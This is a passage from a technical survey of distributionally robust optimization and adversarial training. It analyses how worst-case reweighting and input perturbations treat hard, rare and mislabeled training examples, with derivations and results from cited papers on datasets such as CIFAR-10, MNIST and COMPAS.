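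The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that 70% of the photographs with a certain appearance show waterbirds, but the DRO classifier predicts "landbird" for them. An unrestricted model's output for this appearance can be set without affecting its output for any other. Since the loss is also calibrated, the model would predict "landbird" only if landbirds were the majority after reweighting. The adversary's multiplier for the landbirds must therefore be more than 7/3 times its multiplier for the waterbirds. But a classifier that predicts "landbird" has a higher loss on the waterbirds, so the adversary could raise the expected loss by moving a little weight back to them. This would bring the two multipliers closer together and would not increase the divergence. The original weights were therefore not the worst case, which contradicts the assumption that the adversary had chosen the worst ones.

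This argument compares the label that the model ranks higher with the more probable label, and it does not cover exact ties, which matter when the ball is wide. If the population consists only of such 70–30 photographs, a KL divergence of 0.087 is enough to make the two labels equally likely. At any larger radius, the worst-case logistic loss is lowest when the model gives each label a probability of one half.

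Hu and colleagues trained DRO models with a KL radius of 0.5. On two small two-class datasets, Blood and Fourclass, these models had an average logistic loss of 0.69 under both the ordinary and the worst-case distribution. A model that assigns probability one half to every input has the same loss, $\ln 2$. ERM had higher worst-case losses, at 1.04 and 0.91, but its ordinary losses were only 0.52 and 0.51. The DRO models had a lower worst-case surrogate loss because they no longer made confident predictions.

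Limiting the model class changes the conclusion of Theorem 2. A model from a limited class has to trade some errors against others, so DRO can differ from ERM even with unlimited data. The conclusion of Theorem 1 still holds, because that theorem compares any two classifiers, whatever their model class. Hu and colleagues leave open whether DRO on a finite sample, with a fixed radius, approaches its population version as the sample grows.

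They call this "pessimistic", which needs interpretation because a classifier identical to ERM's has no added drawbacks. Their criticism is that the user has prepared for a very wide range of shifts and gained no extra protection against a higher error rate. Any loss of accuracy, extra computing time or added sensitivity to outliers is then unjustified. The criticism does not apply to a user who acts on the predicted probabilities themselves. If cross-entropy measures what matters in deployment, lowering its worst-case value is a real gain.

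### Restricting the shift to known groups

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to two causes that act together. The loss used in training differs from the error rate in deployment, and the adversary can choose the weight of each example separately. For example, it can give two waterbirds on land different weights if their losses differ.

Their remedy leaves the losses alone and restricts the adversary. The user divides the data into groups, for instance by class, by subcategory, or by the time and place of collection. The proportions of the groups may change, but the distribution within each group may not. The adversary then chooses one weight per group. With the chi-squared divergence and a small radius, the worst-case risk is

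$$R + \sqrt{2\rho}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_z p_z (R_z - R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary risk and $p_z$ and $R_z$ are the share and the risk of group $z$. The second term is the spread of the risk across groups. It remains informative with the 0-1 loss. If waterbirds on land form one group and all the other photographs another, classifier A in the invented test set has a worst-case error rate of 16.4% at $\rho = 0.25$, while B stays at 12%. B now comes out ahead.

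Group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues used it, corresponds to a radius large enough to allow every mixture of the groups. With a smaller radius, the user can balance average performance against the spread across groups. Hu and colleagues suggest setting the radius by cross-validation, since held-out data can estimate both.

They compared ERM, unrestricted DRO and this structured DRO on eight datasets, using linear models and 50 random splits of each dataset into training and test data. One set of tests allowed the class proportions to shift. Another, on four of the datasets, merged classes and allowed the proportions of the original classes to shift. For example, a model trained to tell odd digits from even ones was tested under changes in the mix of digits. The table lists selected error rates in percent for a KL ball of radius 0.5. "Worst mix" is the error rate under the least favorable group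 proportions in the ball.

| Dataset and shift | Ordinary: ERM | Ordinary: DRO | Ordinary: structured | Worst mix: ERM | Worst mix: DRO | Worst mix: structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records), classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Phishing (websites), classes | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Satimage (satellite data), classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
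| MNIST (digits), subcategories | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |
| Letter (printed capitals), subcategories | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |

Unrestricted DRO had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM in all twelve comparisons. By Theorem 1, its worst-case error rate over its own ball was therefore no lower than ERM's, although it achieved the lowest worst-case surrogate loss. It also did worse than ERM under the worst group mix in nine of the twelve comparisons. Hu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to outliers may be the reason, but they did not test this by adding or removing outliers.

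Structured DRO improved on ERM under the worst mix in eleven comparisons and raised the ordinary error rate in eleven. Whether it is worth using depends on how likely the shift is. Suppose the data in use will either match the training data or have the mix that is worst for ERM. On Adult, structured training raises the error by 3.4 points in the first case and lowers it by at least 11.3 in the second, so it lowers the expected error if the shift has a probability above 23%. On the Letter subcategories, it raises the error by 16.7 points in the first case and lowers it by at least 9.1 in the second, so the shift may need a probability as high as 65%. On Satimage with shifting classes, it raised the error by seven points in the first case and gave no improvement in the second. The test also favors structured DRO, because the evaluation used the same groups, divergence and radius as the training.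 It shows that protection against an anticipated shift carries over to new examples, but not whether structured DRO protects against an unanticipated one.

Grouping also limits the influence of mislabeled examples, because the adversary can only reweight whole groups. If 1% of the labels in a group of 5,000 are wrong, they remain 1% of the group however much weight it gets. Grouping helps least against outliers in the rare groups that DRO is meant to protect, where a few wrong labels can make up a larger share. In a group of 56, three wrong labels are more than 5% of the examples, and their weight rises with the group's.

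### Sets that stay too wide

Reweighting adversaries can at least use only examples that exist. Other uncertainty sets admit distributions far from anything observed.

The moment-based sets of early DRO constrain only the mean and the variance (or the covariance matrix). Blanchet and colleagues point out that such a set contains distributions far from the training data even when the tolerances on both moments are close to zero, and more data doesn't remove them. Suppose temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1. The probability of a reading of 25 or more is then about 0.0000003. But a distribution that puts probability 1/26 on 25 and 25/26 on 19.8 has the same mean and variance, so it remains in the set even after a million readings. An engineer who designs for the worst case would overestimate the probability of reaching 25 degrees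 by a factor of about 130,000.

These sets are attractive because they often lead to semidefinite programs, which computers can solve efficiently, and because their excess size does no harm when the best decision depends only on means and variances. A ball around the empirical distribution avoids the problem if its radius suits its purpose. If the ball only has to allow for the randomness of a finite sample, its radius can shrink as the sample grows, as in earlier work that Hu and colleagues cite. They keep their own radius fixed because they want protection against an actual change in the distribution, which more training data would not prevent.

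Wasserstein sets can fail in another way, when the loss grows faster than the cost of moving data. The Wasserstein-1 distance charges the adversary for mass times distance. With a budget $\rho$, it can move a fraction $m$ of the mass by a distance $\rho/m$. If the loss grows like the $k$-th power of the distance, this adds about

$$m \left(\frac{\rho}{m}\right)^k = \rho^k\, m^{1-k}$$

to the expected loss. For $k = 1$ the result is $\rho$, whatever $m$ is. For $k = 2$ it is $\rho^2/m$, which goes to infinity as $m$ goes to zero. In the temperature example with squared error and a budget of 0.1, moving 1% of the mass by 10 degrees adds about 1, and moving 0.01% by 1,000 degrees adds about 100. (The adversary may split an observation and move only part of its mass.) Every estimate then has an infinite worst-case loss, even one that ignores the data altogether, so the objective can't tell a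 good estimate from a bad one.

A better match between cost and loss repairs this. Blanchet and colleagues review the case of linear regression with squared error, a cost equal to the squared distance, and fixed outputs $y$. The worst-case loss is then finite:

$$\left( \sqrt{\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\ell]} + \sqrt{\rho}\,\|\theta\| \right)^2.$$

The uncertainty set becomes a penalty on large parameters. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, which grows only linearly, the plain distance is enough to keep the worst case finite, and the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus $\rho\|\theta\|$. Bounded data, such as pixel values, also do this. A finite worst case can still be too pessimistic. To address this, Blanchet and colleagues mention a further restriction, under which the adversary may scatter each data point but must leave its average position unchanged. This restriction leads to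 ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes the squared size of the parameters.

### The order of moves

The sets so far describe what might happen after training, and Blanchet and colleagues argue from timing that such sets should be used only for that case. In game terms, the adversary moves after the learner has chosen $\theta$, so the learner should prepare for the adversary's best reply, which means solving the min-max problem of DRO. They apply the same reasoning to a sample that is too small, because its effect also appears only after training.

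When the data is contaminated, the adversary acts before the learner. The learner can therefore try to undo the damage, which leads to the optimistic min-min objective of robust statistics.

In the ten-example case from the derivations, eight losses were 0.2, a rare valid example had a loss of 1.0 and a mislabeled one had a loss of 4.0. If the learner may discard one example, the min-min rule drops the mislabeled one and the mean loss falls from 0.66 to 0.29. If it may discard two, it drops the rare example as well. The timing argument is a reason to discard the mislabeled example, but the rule uses only the losses. It works when the outliers have higher losses than everything else and the learner knows roughly how many there are.

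The argument also assumes that only one kind of problem is present. But a hospital may train a model on records with coding errors and then use it in a different city. It then needs both to correct the data and to prepare for a distribution shift, so some methods for contaminated data combine the two steps.

### The reply from confidence sets

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, call the min-min formulation "antithetical to a robust formulation". They grant that it reproduces well-known robust methods, as Nan Jiang and Weijun Xie argued in 2021, but object that its protection against corruption is justified by this resemblance rather than derived from first principles. They keep the worst case and instead ask which distributions could be the true one, given the corrupted data.

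Their adversary moves up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution's mass anywhere it likes, and then $n$ examples come from the result. A confidence set is a rule that turns the data into a set of candidate distributions. They require the chance that the set misses the truth to shrink faster than about $e^{-\rho n}$, and they look for the smallest set that achieves this. Their answer is

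$$S(\hat P) = \{P : \text{some } Q \text{ has } \mathrm{KL}(\hat P, Q) \le \rho \text{ and } \mathrm{TV}(Q, P) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $Q$ is a possible corrupted distribution. The total variation distance TV is the fraction of probability mass that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and the KL condition allows for sampling error. The KL divergence takes its arguments in the opposite order from reweighting DRO, so $Q$ may have mass where there are no data.

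They prove that any rule that meets the requirement, and varies continuously with the data, must produce a set that contains $S(\hat P)$, whatever the data turn out to be. Suppose a rule left out some $P$ in $S(\hat P)$. Then there is a corrupted version $Q$ of $P$ that yields data close to $\hat P$ with a probability of at least about $e^{-\rho n}$. By continuity the rule would leave out $P$ for those data too, and it would miss the truth too often. (For continuous data $S(\hat P)$ is itself slightly too small to meet the requirement, but an arbitrarily small enlargement of it does.)

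This smallest set is still very large if the true distribution can be anything. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it contains the distribution that keeps 99% of the empirical mass and puts the other 1% at any point, such as a temperature of a million degrees. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case loss is infinite. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero doesn't help, because the allowance for sampling error alone lets a share $1 - e^{-\rho}$ of the mass go anywhere. If the loss is bounded, the worst case is finite, but it emphasizes high-loss examples, as reweighting DRO does.

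Chan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any assumption about the clean data rather than to the worst-case approach. Without such an assumption, a reading of 20,000 degrees is as legitimate as any other, and a cautious learner has to take it seriously. The result changes if we assume that clean readings follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, and that about 1% of readings may be corrupt. The ordinary average of the hundred readings in the earlier example was 219.8. If that were the true mean, the ninety-nine readings of 20 would all lie about 200 standard deviations away, and nearly all of them would have to be corrupt. The confidence set therefore excludes 219.8 and keeps values near 20, so the worst-case approach discounts the outlier, as robust statistics would.

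They make the connection exact for estimating the center of a symmetric, log-concave distribution, a class that includes the normal. An interval of fixed width around a single estimate can meet the requirement only if its half-width is at least the largest radius that $S(\hat P)$ can have, and an estimator that Huber proposed in 1964 attains this limit. For normal data, each reading's influence on Huber's estimate is proportional to its distance from the estimate, up to a cap, so the reading of 20,000 has no more influence than any other reading that reaches the cap. The optimal estimator for normal data is the mean when there is no corruption, and the median when there is corruption but no requirement on how fast the chance of a miss shrinks.

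The worst-case set can be tighter than Huber's interval. With 10% corruption, $\rho = 0.4$ and a standard deviation of 1, Huber's interval needs a half-width of 1.8. With enough data, the radius of the worst-case set falls to 1.48 or less.

Restricting the family of clean distributions makes computation harder, because $S(\hat P)$ then need not be convex and can split into separate pieces. In one normal example, it consists of the values from −2 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 2. Chan and colleagues call the computation generally intractable in this setting and regard Huber's estimator as the practical substitute.

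Their result shows that worst-case reasoning need not amplify outliers, but only when the unknown is a single number. They decline to discuss whether their assumption about clean data is justified in practice, and for photographs nobody can write down a family of distributions that includes the crane chick and excludes the mislabeled egret. Hu and colleagues use groups to restrict how the distribution may change, not to describe what clean data look like. A user who faces both outliers and distribution shift would need both kinds of knowledge.

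The smallest confidence set may also not be the right standard for pessimism. Chan and colleagues acknowledge earlier results, for divergence and Wasserstein balls, in which DRO has good guarantees even though the ball does not contain the true distribution with high probability. Those guarantees typically hold only when the losses that the model can produce are limited in complexity. Under that condition, a learner can use a smaller ball than the confidence-set argument requires.

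## Models: what worst-case perturbation does to hard and mislabeled examples

Adversarial training keeps every example's weight at $1/n$. Unlike a reweighting adversary, its adversary cannot shift weight from easy photographs to the mislabeled egret. It can only raise each example's loss separately, so an example can gain extra influence only through its own loss and gradient.

### A linear classifier under attack

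For a linear classifier, we can calculate the effect of a worst-case perturbation exactly. Let the label be $y = \pm 1$ and the margin be $m = y(w^\top x + b)$. An attacker who may change every coordinate of the input by up to $r$ does the most damage by moving each one by $r$ in the direction that lowers the margin. This lowers the margin of every example by the same amount, $r\|w\|_1$, which is $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With a hundred weights of size 0.1 and $r = 0.1$, the margin falls by 1.

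Under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude $1/(1+e^m)$. The table gives this gradient factor and the loss before and after an attack that lowers each margin by 1.

| Example | Margin | Gradient factor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 → 3 | 0.018 → 0.047 | 0.02 → 0.05 |
| Near the boundary | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.378 → 0.622 | 0.47 → 0.97 |
| Confidently mislabeled | −4 → −5 | 0.982 → 0.993 | 4.02 → 5.01 |

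The mislabeled example's loss rises the most, by almost 1, but its gradient factor hardly changes because it was already close to its maximum of 1. The example near the boundary has the largest absolute increase in gradient factor, 0.245. This is the largest increase the attack can cause at any margin, because the logistic gradient changes fastest around zero and the attack moves this example's margin from 0.5 to −0.5. The easy example has the largest relative increase in gradient factor, by a factor of 2.6.

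A mislabeled example can therefore lose influence relative to the other examples. In the ten examples from the derivations, an attack that lowers every margin by 1 reduces the mislabeled example's share of the total gradient magnitude from 32% to 21%, whereas KL reweighting raised it to 94%. The same attack reduces the rare example's share from 21% to 17%.

These shares leave out a change in the direction of the gradient. Smaller weights reduce the damage an attack can do, so each example now also pulls the weights toward zero, in proportion to its gradient factor. The mislabeled example in the table pulls about 20 times as hard as the easy one. The calculation also depends on the model being linear. In a deep network, an attack can lower some margins much more than others.

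### The gradient gap between hard and easy examples

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks add more difficulty to hard examples than to easy ones, measuring difficulty by the size of an example's loss gradient. Theorem 2 uses a linear logistic model and two correctly classified examples, a hard one at distance $d_1$ from the decision boundary and an easy one at a larger distance $d_2$. The attack moves both toward the boundary by $r$. If $r < (d_1 + d_2)/2$, the attack widens the gap between their gradient sizes.

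The proof assumes that all inputs have nearly the same length, which leaves only the gradient factors to compare:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d_1 - r}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{d_2 - r}}.$$

This gap is the drop in the gradient factor over an interval of fixed length $d_2 - d_1$. The factor drops fastest at the boundary, so the gap is widest when the boundary lies midway between the two shifted examples, at $r = (d_1+d_2)/2$. For margins of 0.5 and 4, an attack of size 1 widens the gap from 0.360 to 0.575. By symmetry, the gap stays above its original value until $r$ reaches $d_1 + d_2$, twice the limit in the theorem.

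The theorem depends on the hard example being correctly classified. If we allow negative margins, the same symmetry shows that the gap widens only when $r$ is smaller than the sum of the two margins. For the easy and the confidently mislabeled examples in the table, that sum is zero, so every attack narrows the gap. At $r = 1$ it falls from 0.964 to 0.946. The theorem therefore applies to the crane in fog if the model barely classifies it correctly, but not to an egret mislabeled as a crane that the model confidently classifies as something else. If the model later begins to fit the wrong label, the egret's margin rises toward zero and the same reasoning starts to apply to it.

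Lee and colleagues looked for the gap in networks trained on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0, 2, 4 and 8 on a 0-to-255 pixel scale. They used the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label as a substitute for gradient size. Late in training, this distance was small for the 10,000 easiest images at every radius, but for the 10,000 hardest it rose considerably with the radius. This compares four different networks, whereas the theorem applies to a fixed model. A closer test is their comparison within the radius-8 network, where perturbing the images increased the distance more for hard examples than for easy ones.

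A larger gradient is not harmful in itself, since hard examples might be the ones the model most needs to learn from.

### A model in which hard examples lack robust features

Lee and colleagues build a second model to show that worst-case perturbation can do harm. It has three kinds of features. A robust feature is strong enough to remain useful under attack. Non-robust features are informative on unperturbed inputs, but an attack can reverse them. A memorization feature occurs only in hard examples. It is as strong as a robust feature in training but weak in examples outside the training set. The table gives the average product of each feature and the label, with $0 < \beta < 1$ and $\beta\mu < r < \mu$. Every nonzero feature has normal noise with variance 1.

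| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | Unseen hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | $\mu$ | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust (many) | $\beta\mu$ | $\beta\mu$ | $\beta\mu$ |
| Memorization | 0 | $\mu$ | $\beta\mu$ |

Let $q$ be the share of hard examples in the training set. Lee and colleagues train a linear classifier under attack, with a weight vector of length 1 and a loss that stays linear over the inputs they allow. The best weights are zero for the non-robust features, because an attack of size $r$ outweighs an average of $\beta\mu$. The remaining weights are

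$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{(1-q)^2 + q^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{memo}} = \frac{q}{\sqrt{(1-q)^2+q^2}}.$$

Adding hard examples to a fixed set of normal ones therefore moves weight from the robust feature to the memorization feature. By Theorem 6, both standard and robust accuracy on unseen normal examples then fall. By Theorem 7, standard accuracy on unseen hard examples rises, but robust accuracy on them falls. This loss of robust accuracy on both kinds of example would be a reason to limit the influence of hard examples in adversarial training.

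This conclusion depends largely on the proofs' assumption that the bias $b$ is nonzero and stays fixed as $q$ changes. If $b = 0$, a normal example's predicted class depends only on the sign of its robust feature, so shrinking $w_{\text{robust}}$ changes nothing as long as it stays positive. The decline in the theorem occurs because a fixed nonzero bias has more influence on the prediction when the weight is smaller. The training problem does not produce this bias, and there is no obvious reason to expect it with balanced classes. The decline can also be tiny. With $\mu = 2$, $r = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, raising the share of hard examples from zero to 20% lowers robust accuracy on normal examples from 81.2% to 81.1%. With $b = 0$, it stays at 84.1%.

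The derivation also assumes that the attacker does not change features whose value is zero. The usual attack can change them too. In that case, a positive weight on the memorization feature exposes every example to an attack of size $r$, but only the share $q$ benefits. The weight therefore helps overall only if $q\mu > r$. With the same numbers, this would require more than half of the training set to be hard. Below that share, the model learns a memorization weight of zero, and the hard examples do not harm the normal ones.

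Robust accuracy on unseen hard examples falls because of how the model defines them. With no weight on the memorization feature, the classifier relies on the bias alone and gets half of a balanced set right. Increasing the weight raises robust accuracy if the feature's average exceeds the perturbation size $r$ and lowers it if the average is below $r$. Lee and colleagues set the average to $\beta\mu$, which is below $r$, so robust accuracy can only fall. This may not hold for rare valid examples. If the crane chick's brown down is as distinctive on unseen chicks as on those in training, the average stays at $\mu$, and more chicks in training would improve robust accuracy on chicks.

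Mislabeled examples don't fit the model's definition of a hard example either. Hard examples have correct labels and no robust feature, whereas an egret labeled "crane" may have a clear robust feature that points to "egret".

In the first of three tests of their assumption, Lee and colleagues adversarially trained one network with the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and another without them. The first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those images, and the second got 0%. For the 5,000 easiest images, accuracy remained substantial even when the network had not trained on them. They infer that hard examples must have a feature that works only in training. But wrong labels would produce the same pattern, because a network that has not trained on a mislabeled egret will call it an egret and be marked wrong. Selection may also explain part of the contrast, since they chose the hard images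 for how often they were misclassified during training.

In the second test, they trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images. Standard training worked about equally well, with 77.6% and 78.5% test accuracy, which suggests that most of the hard images have correct labels. Adversarial training on the easy images reached a robust accuracy of 39.6%, but training on the hard ones reached only 8.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing. This supports the idea that the hard images contain little a network can use under attack. In a similar experiment, *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found severe overfitting on the hardest 10,000 images and none on the easiest, but still concluded that hard examples can help if training uses them adaptively.

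In the third test, Lee and colleagues randomized the labels of the 5,000 hardest images before adversarial training. Standard accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.3%, but robust accuracy fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%. They had expected robust accuracy to stay about the same, because the network still puts weight on the memorization feature, even if that weight is wrong. Randomizing the labels of the 5,000 easiest images instead lowered both standard and robust accuracy.

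Experiments thus give the assumption some support, and the theorems add little to it. The main evidence for removing hard examples is the gains in robust accuracy that Lee and colleagues measured after removing them.

### How fitting wrong labels makes a classifier vulnerable

A more direct argument about mislabeled examples applies to any classifier that fits all its training labels, however it was trained. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) asked in *How benign is benign overfitting?* why networks can fit many wrong labels with little loss of test accuracy and yet become easy to attack.

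Their theorem starts from $K$ small regions of the input space, each a ball of radius $r/2$. Together the balls hold a share $c_1$ of the population, and each holds at least $c_2/K$. All inputs in a ball have the same true class. Each training label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. If the number of training examples satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{K}{\varepsilon c_2} \log \frac{K}{\gamma},$$

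then with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ at radius $r$.

In the proof, each training example falls into a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least $\varepsilon c_2/K$. The chance that this never happens in $n$ draws is at most $e^{-\varepsilon c_2 n/K}$, which is at most $\gamma/K$ by the condition on $n$. By a union bound over the $K$ balls, every ball contains a mislabeled example with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Two points in the same ball are at most $r$ apart, so an attacker can move any test input in a ball onto the mislabeled training example there. The classifier has fitted that example's wrong label, so it misclassifies the moved input.

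Suppose 100 balls of equal mass hold 90% of the population and 1% of labels are wrong. With about 84,500 training examples, there is a 95% chance that at least 90% of test inputs are open to attack. Test error without an attack can still be zero, because a classifier that fits the wrong labels could be wrong only at the exact positions of those training examples, where a new input has practically no chance of landing.

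Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a toy version of MNIST. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one image of a zero and one image of a one. They then flipped a fraction of the labels, trained a small network to fit them, and attacked it with a pixel radius of 64/255. When the pixel noise was weak, the copies were so similar that the network couldn't fit the flipped labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network fitted all the flipped labels. At a pixel-noise variance of 1, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label-noise rates while adversarial error rose sharply.

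The network's internal representations also matched the proof, with most successful attacks ending up close to mislabeled training examples of the opposite class. After 20 training iterations, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and far fewer attacks succeeded than after 160, when it had fitted both. This is early evidence from two source images and a small network. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error again grew much faster with label noise than test error did.

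### Sample size and the kind of label error

The theorem does not explain the MNIST result, as one of its authors later showed. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) call its assumptions "extremely strong", because nobody knows whether real images fall into dense balls of a single class. Their replacement theorem holds for any distribution. If a region holds a share $c$ of the population, $N$ balls of radius $r/2$ are needed to cover it, and $n \ge \frac{8N}{c\,\varepsilon}\log\frac{2N}{\gamma}$, then every classifier that fits the noisy labels has an adversarial error of at least $c/4$, again with probability at least $1-\gamma$.

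The difficulty is the size of $N$. Covering the whole space of possible MNIST images at $r = 0.2$ takes $5^{784}$ balls, or about $10^{548}$, while the training set has 60,000 images. Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate of the sample size is even larger. Fewer balls can be enough if the data concentrate in a smaller region, but no general theorem can do much better. Paleka and Sanyal prove that, for data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy examples and still resist almost all attacks, because the examples are so far apart that each wrong label affects only a small neighborhood.

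The vulnerability of real networks must then come partly from how they fit wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line in a two-dimensional space. One type of classifier fits each mislabeled point with a tiny interval and is hard to attack. Another fits the same labels with T-shaped regions whose wide tops extend over neighboring points, so an attacker can reach them by moving those points slightly off the line. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks may do something similar, but they don't claim that this is the exact mechanism.

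The harm from label errors also depends on where they fall. Errors spread uniformly over the data are nearly the worst case. Given twice the perturbation radius and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, they do at least about half as much damage as errors placed by an adversary. Errors confined to small groups can be much less harmful. If half the population belongs to a few large groups and half to very many small ones, uniform errors soon reach every large group and expose it to attack, while the same number of errors among the small groups exposes only the few they hit.

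Human labeling errors seem to resemble the milder case. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, and clearly more robust than networks trained with the same rate of uniformly random errors. The mislabeled images also tended to be atypical. Experiments with random label flips, including the toy MNIST test, may therefore overstate the damage from ordinary labeling mistakes.

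### Which labels adversarial training leaves unfitted

These results assume that the classifier fits the wrong labels, which is harder under adversarial training. Any two examples in one of the theorem's balls are within $r$ of each other, so if their labels differ, no classifier can fit both labels under attack. The correctly labeled examples usually outnumber the mislabeled ones, so training is more likely to fit the correct labels.

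Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A network with standard training fitted every label. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had randomized labels, but it still fitted most of the noise. If the experiment used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, since a random label is right one time in ten, and the network fitted about 7,000 of them.

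Adversarial training also failed to fit rare valid examples. On CIFAR-10, the training images it misclassified were unusually dependent on being in the training set, meaning that a network would be unlikely to classify them correctly without training on them. Sanyal and colleagues found several test images that closely resembled one of these training images. The adversarially trained network misclassified both images in each pair, while the standard network classified both correctly. The pairs were picked by hand, so they don't show how common the effect is. In a synthetic test with circles of different sizes, adversarial training kept a wide margin around the large circles but did not fit the small ones. Adversarial training can thus treat rare valid examples and mislabeled ones alike by fitting neither, even though it does not reweight examples.

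This seems to conflict with the 100% robust accuracy that Lee and colleagues report on the hardest images. They trained a large network for 200 epochs (passes through the data), which may have been long enough to fit examples that shorter training fails to fit.

Fitting wrong labels does not always harm an adversarially trained model. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible standard and adversarial error when the perturbations are moderate and the data come from a mixture of light-tailed distributions. This is compatible with the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, because a linear classifier can generally fit arbitrary labels only when the inputs have about as many dimensions as there are examples. With that many dimensions,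 a test input may have no mislabeled example within the attacker's perturbation range.

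## Experiments that remove, add or relabel training examples

Weights and gradients show which examples influence a model, but not how much they harm it. To measure the harm, researchers edit the training set and retrain the model. If certain examples damage the model, removing them should improve it and adding similar ones should make it worse.

Experimenters don't know in advance which examples are outliers, so they choose them by loss or by how often the model misclassifies them. In the bird example, either rule could remove the chick and the crane in fog along with the egret.

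### High-loss records and flipped labels on COMPAS

Zhai and colleagues edited COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. Their training set had 5,049 records. They trained a small neural network with ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO, and measured test accuracy on average and in the worst of four overlapping groups (White, all other races, male and female).

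On the original data, both DRO methods did worse than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. To test whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained an ERM model, removed the 200 training records with the highest loss, and repeated this with a new model until they had removed 1,000 records, about a fifth of the data. When they trained all three methods on the remaining 4,049 records, DRO became stable and accurate. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels. ERM lost a little accuracy, while both DRO methods lost much more and became unstable again.

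They show these results only as curves. For the original data they also report average accuracies over ten runs, using the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.9 | 67.3 |

With a well-chosen checkpoint, DRO therefore lost at most about 1.5 points. But choosing that checkpoint required validation data with group labels, and Zhai and colleagues found no satisfactory way to choose one without them. Because DRO is unstable during training, a user without these labels may stop at a bad checkpoint.

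COMPAS is also a poor test of DRO's benefits, because ERM's accuracy on its worst group was only half a point below its average. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair across 16 groups, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 66.4% but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. CVaR was again unstable, and its average test accuracy varied between epochs with a standard deviation of 11.5 points, compared with 0.7 for ERM.

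### Label errors or unpredictable outcomes

The removal test is good evidence that high-loss records cause the instability on COMPAS, but it doesn't establish that they are outliers. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove valid records and miss some outliers. It probably removes many valid records here, because the ERM model is wrong about 31% of the people in the test set, which suggests that many defendants with similar records had different outcomes.

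Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 30 of them reoffended. A model's best prediction is a 30% chance of reoffending for each, which gives the reoffenders a loss of $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$ and the others a loss of 0.36. All the labels are right, but the procedure would remove the reoffenders first. Removing ten of them lowers the predicted chance to 22% and raises the loss of the remaining twenty to 1.50, so the procedure is even more likely to remove them in the next round.

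Groups like this could also explain why DRO's accuracy jumped. If the whole dataset looked like this, with 30% of people reoffending, CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$ would put 60% of its weight on the reoffenders whenever the model predicted less than a 50% chance of reoffending. Predicting a 30% chance for everyone would give a CVaR of 0.87, while predicting 50% would give 0.69, the lowest possible value. Moving the prediction from 49% to 51% would change the objective by less than 0.02, but it would switch the predicted outcome for everyone and reduce accuracy from 70% to 30%.

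This fits another observation by Zhai and colleagues, that DRO's training and test losses fell steadily while its accuracy swung up and down. They concluded that the optimizer was working and that outliers caused the swings. Correctly labeled defendants with conflicting outcomes could produce the same pattern. In that case, part of the problem is over-pessimism, and a larger $\alpha$ would help without any data cleaning. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the best prediction in the example is 37.5%, well away from one half.

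On CelebA, CVaR reached its best worst-group accuracy at $\alpha = 0.1$, about twelve times the smallest group's share of the data. This result fits either explanation, since a larger $\alpha$ also limits the weight on outliers.

Flipping labels gives clearer evidence about outliers because the experimenters introduced the errors themselves. A high rate of random label errors harmed DRO much more than ERM, but the experiment doesn't show how many errors the original COMPAS data contained or how much of the original instability came from them.

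### Results on unedited data

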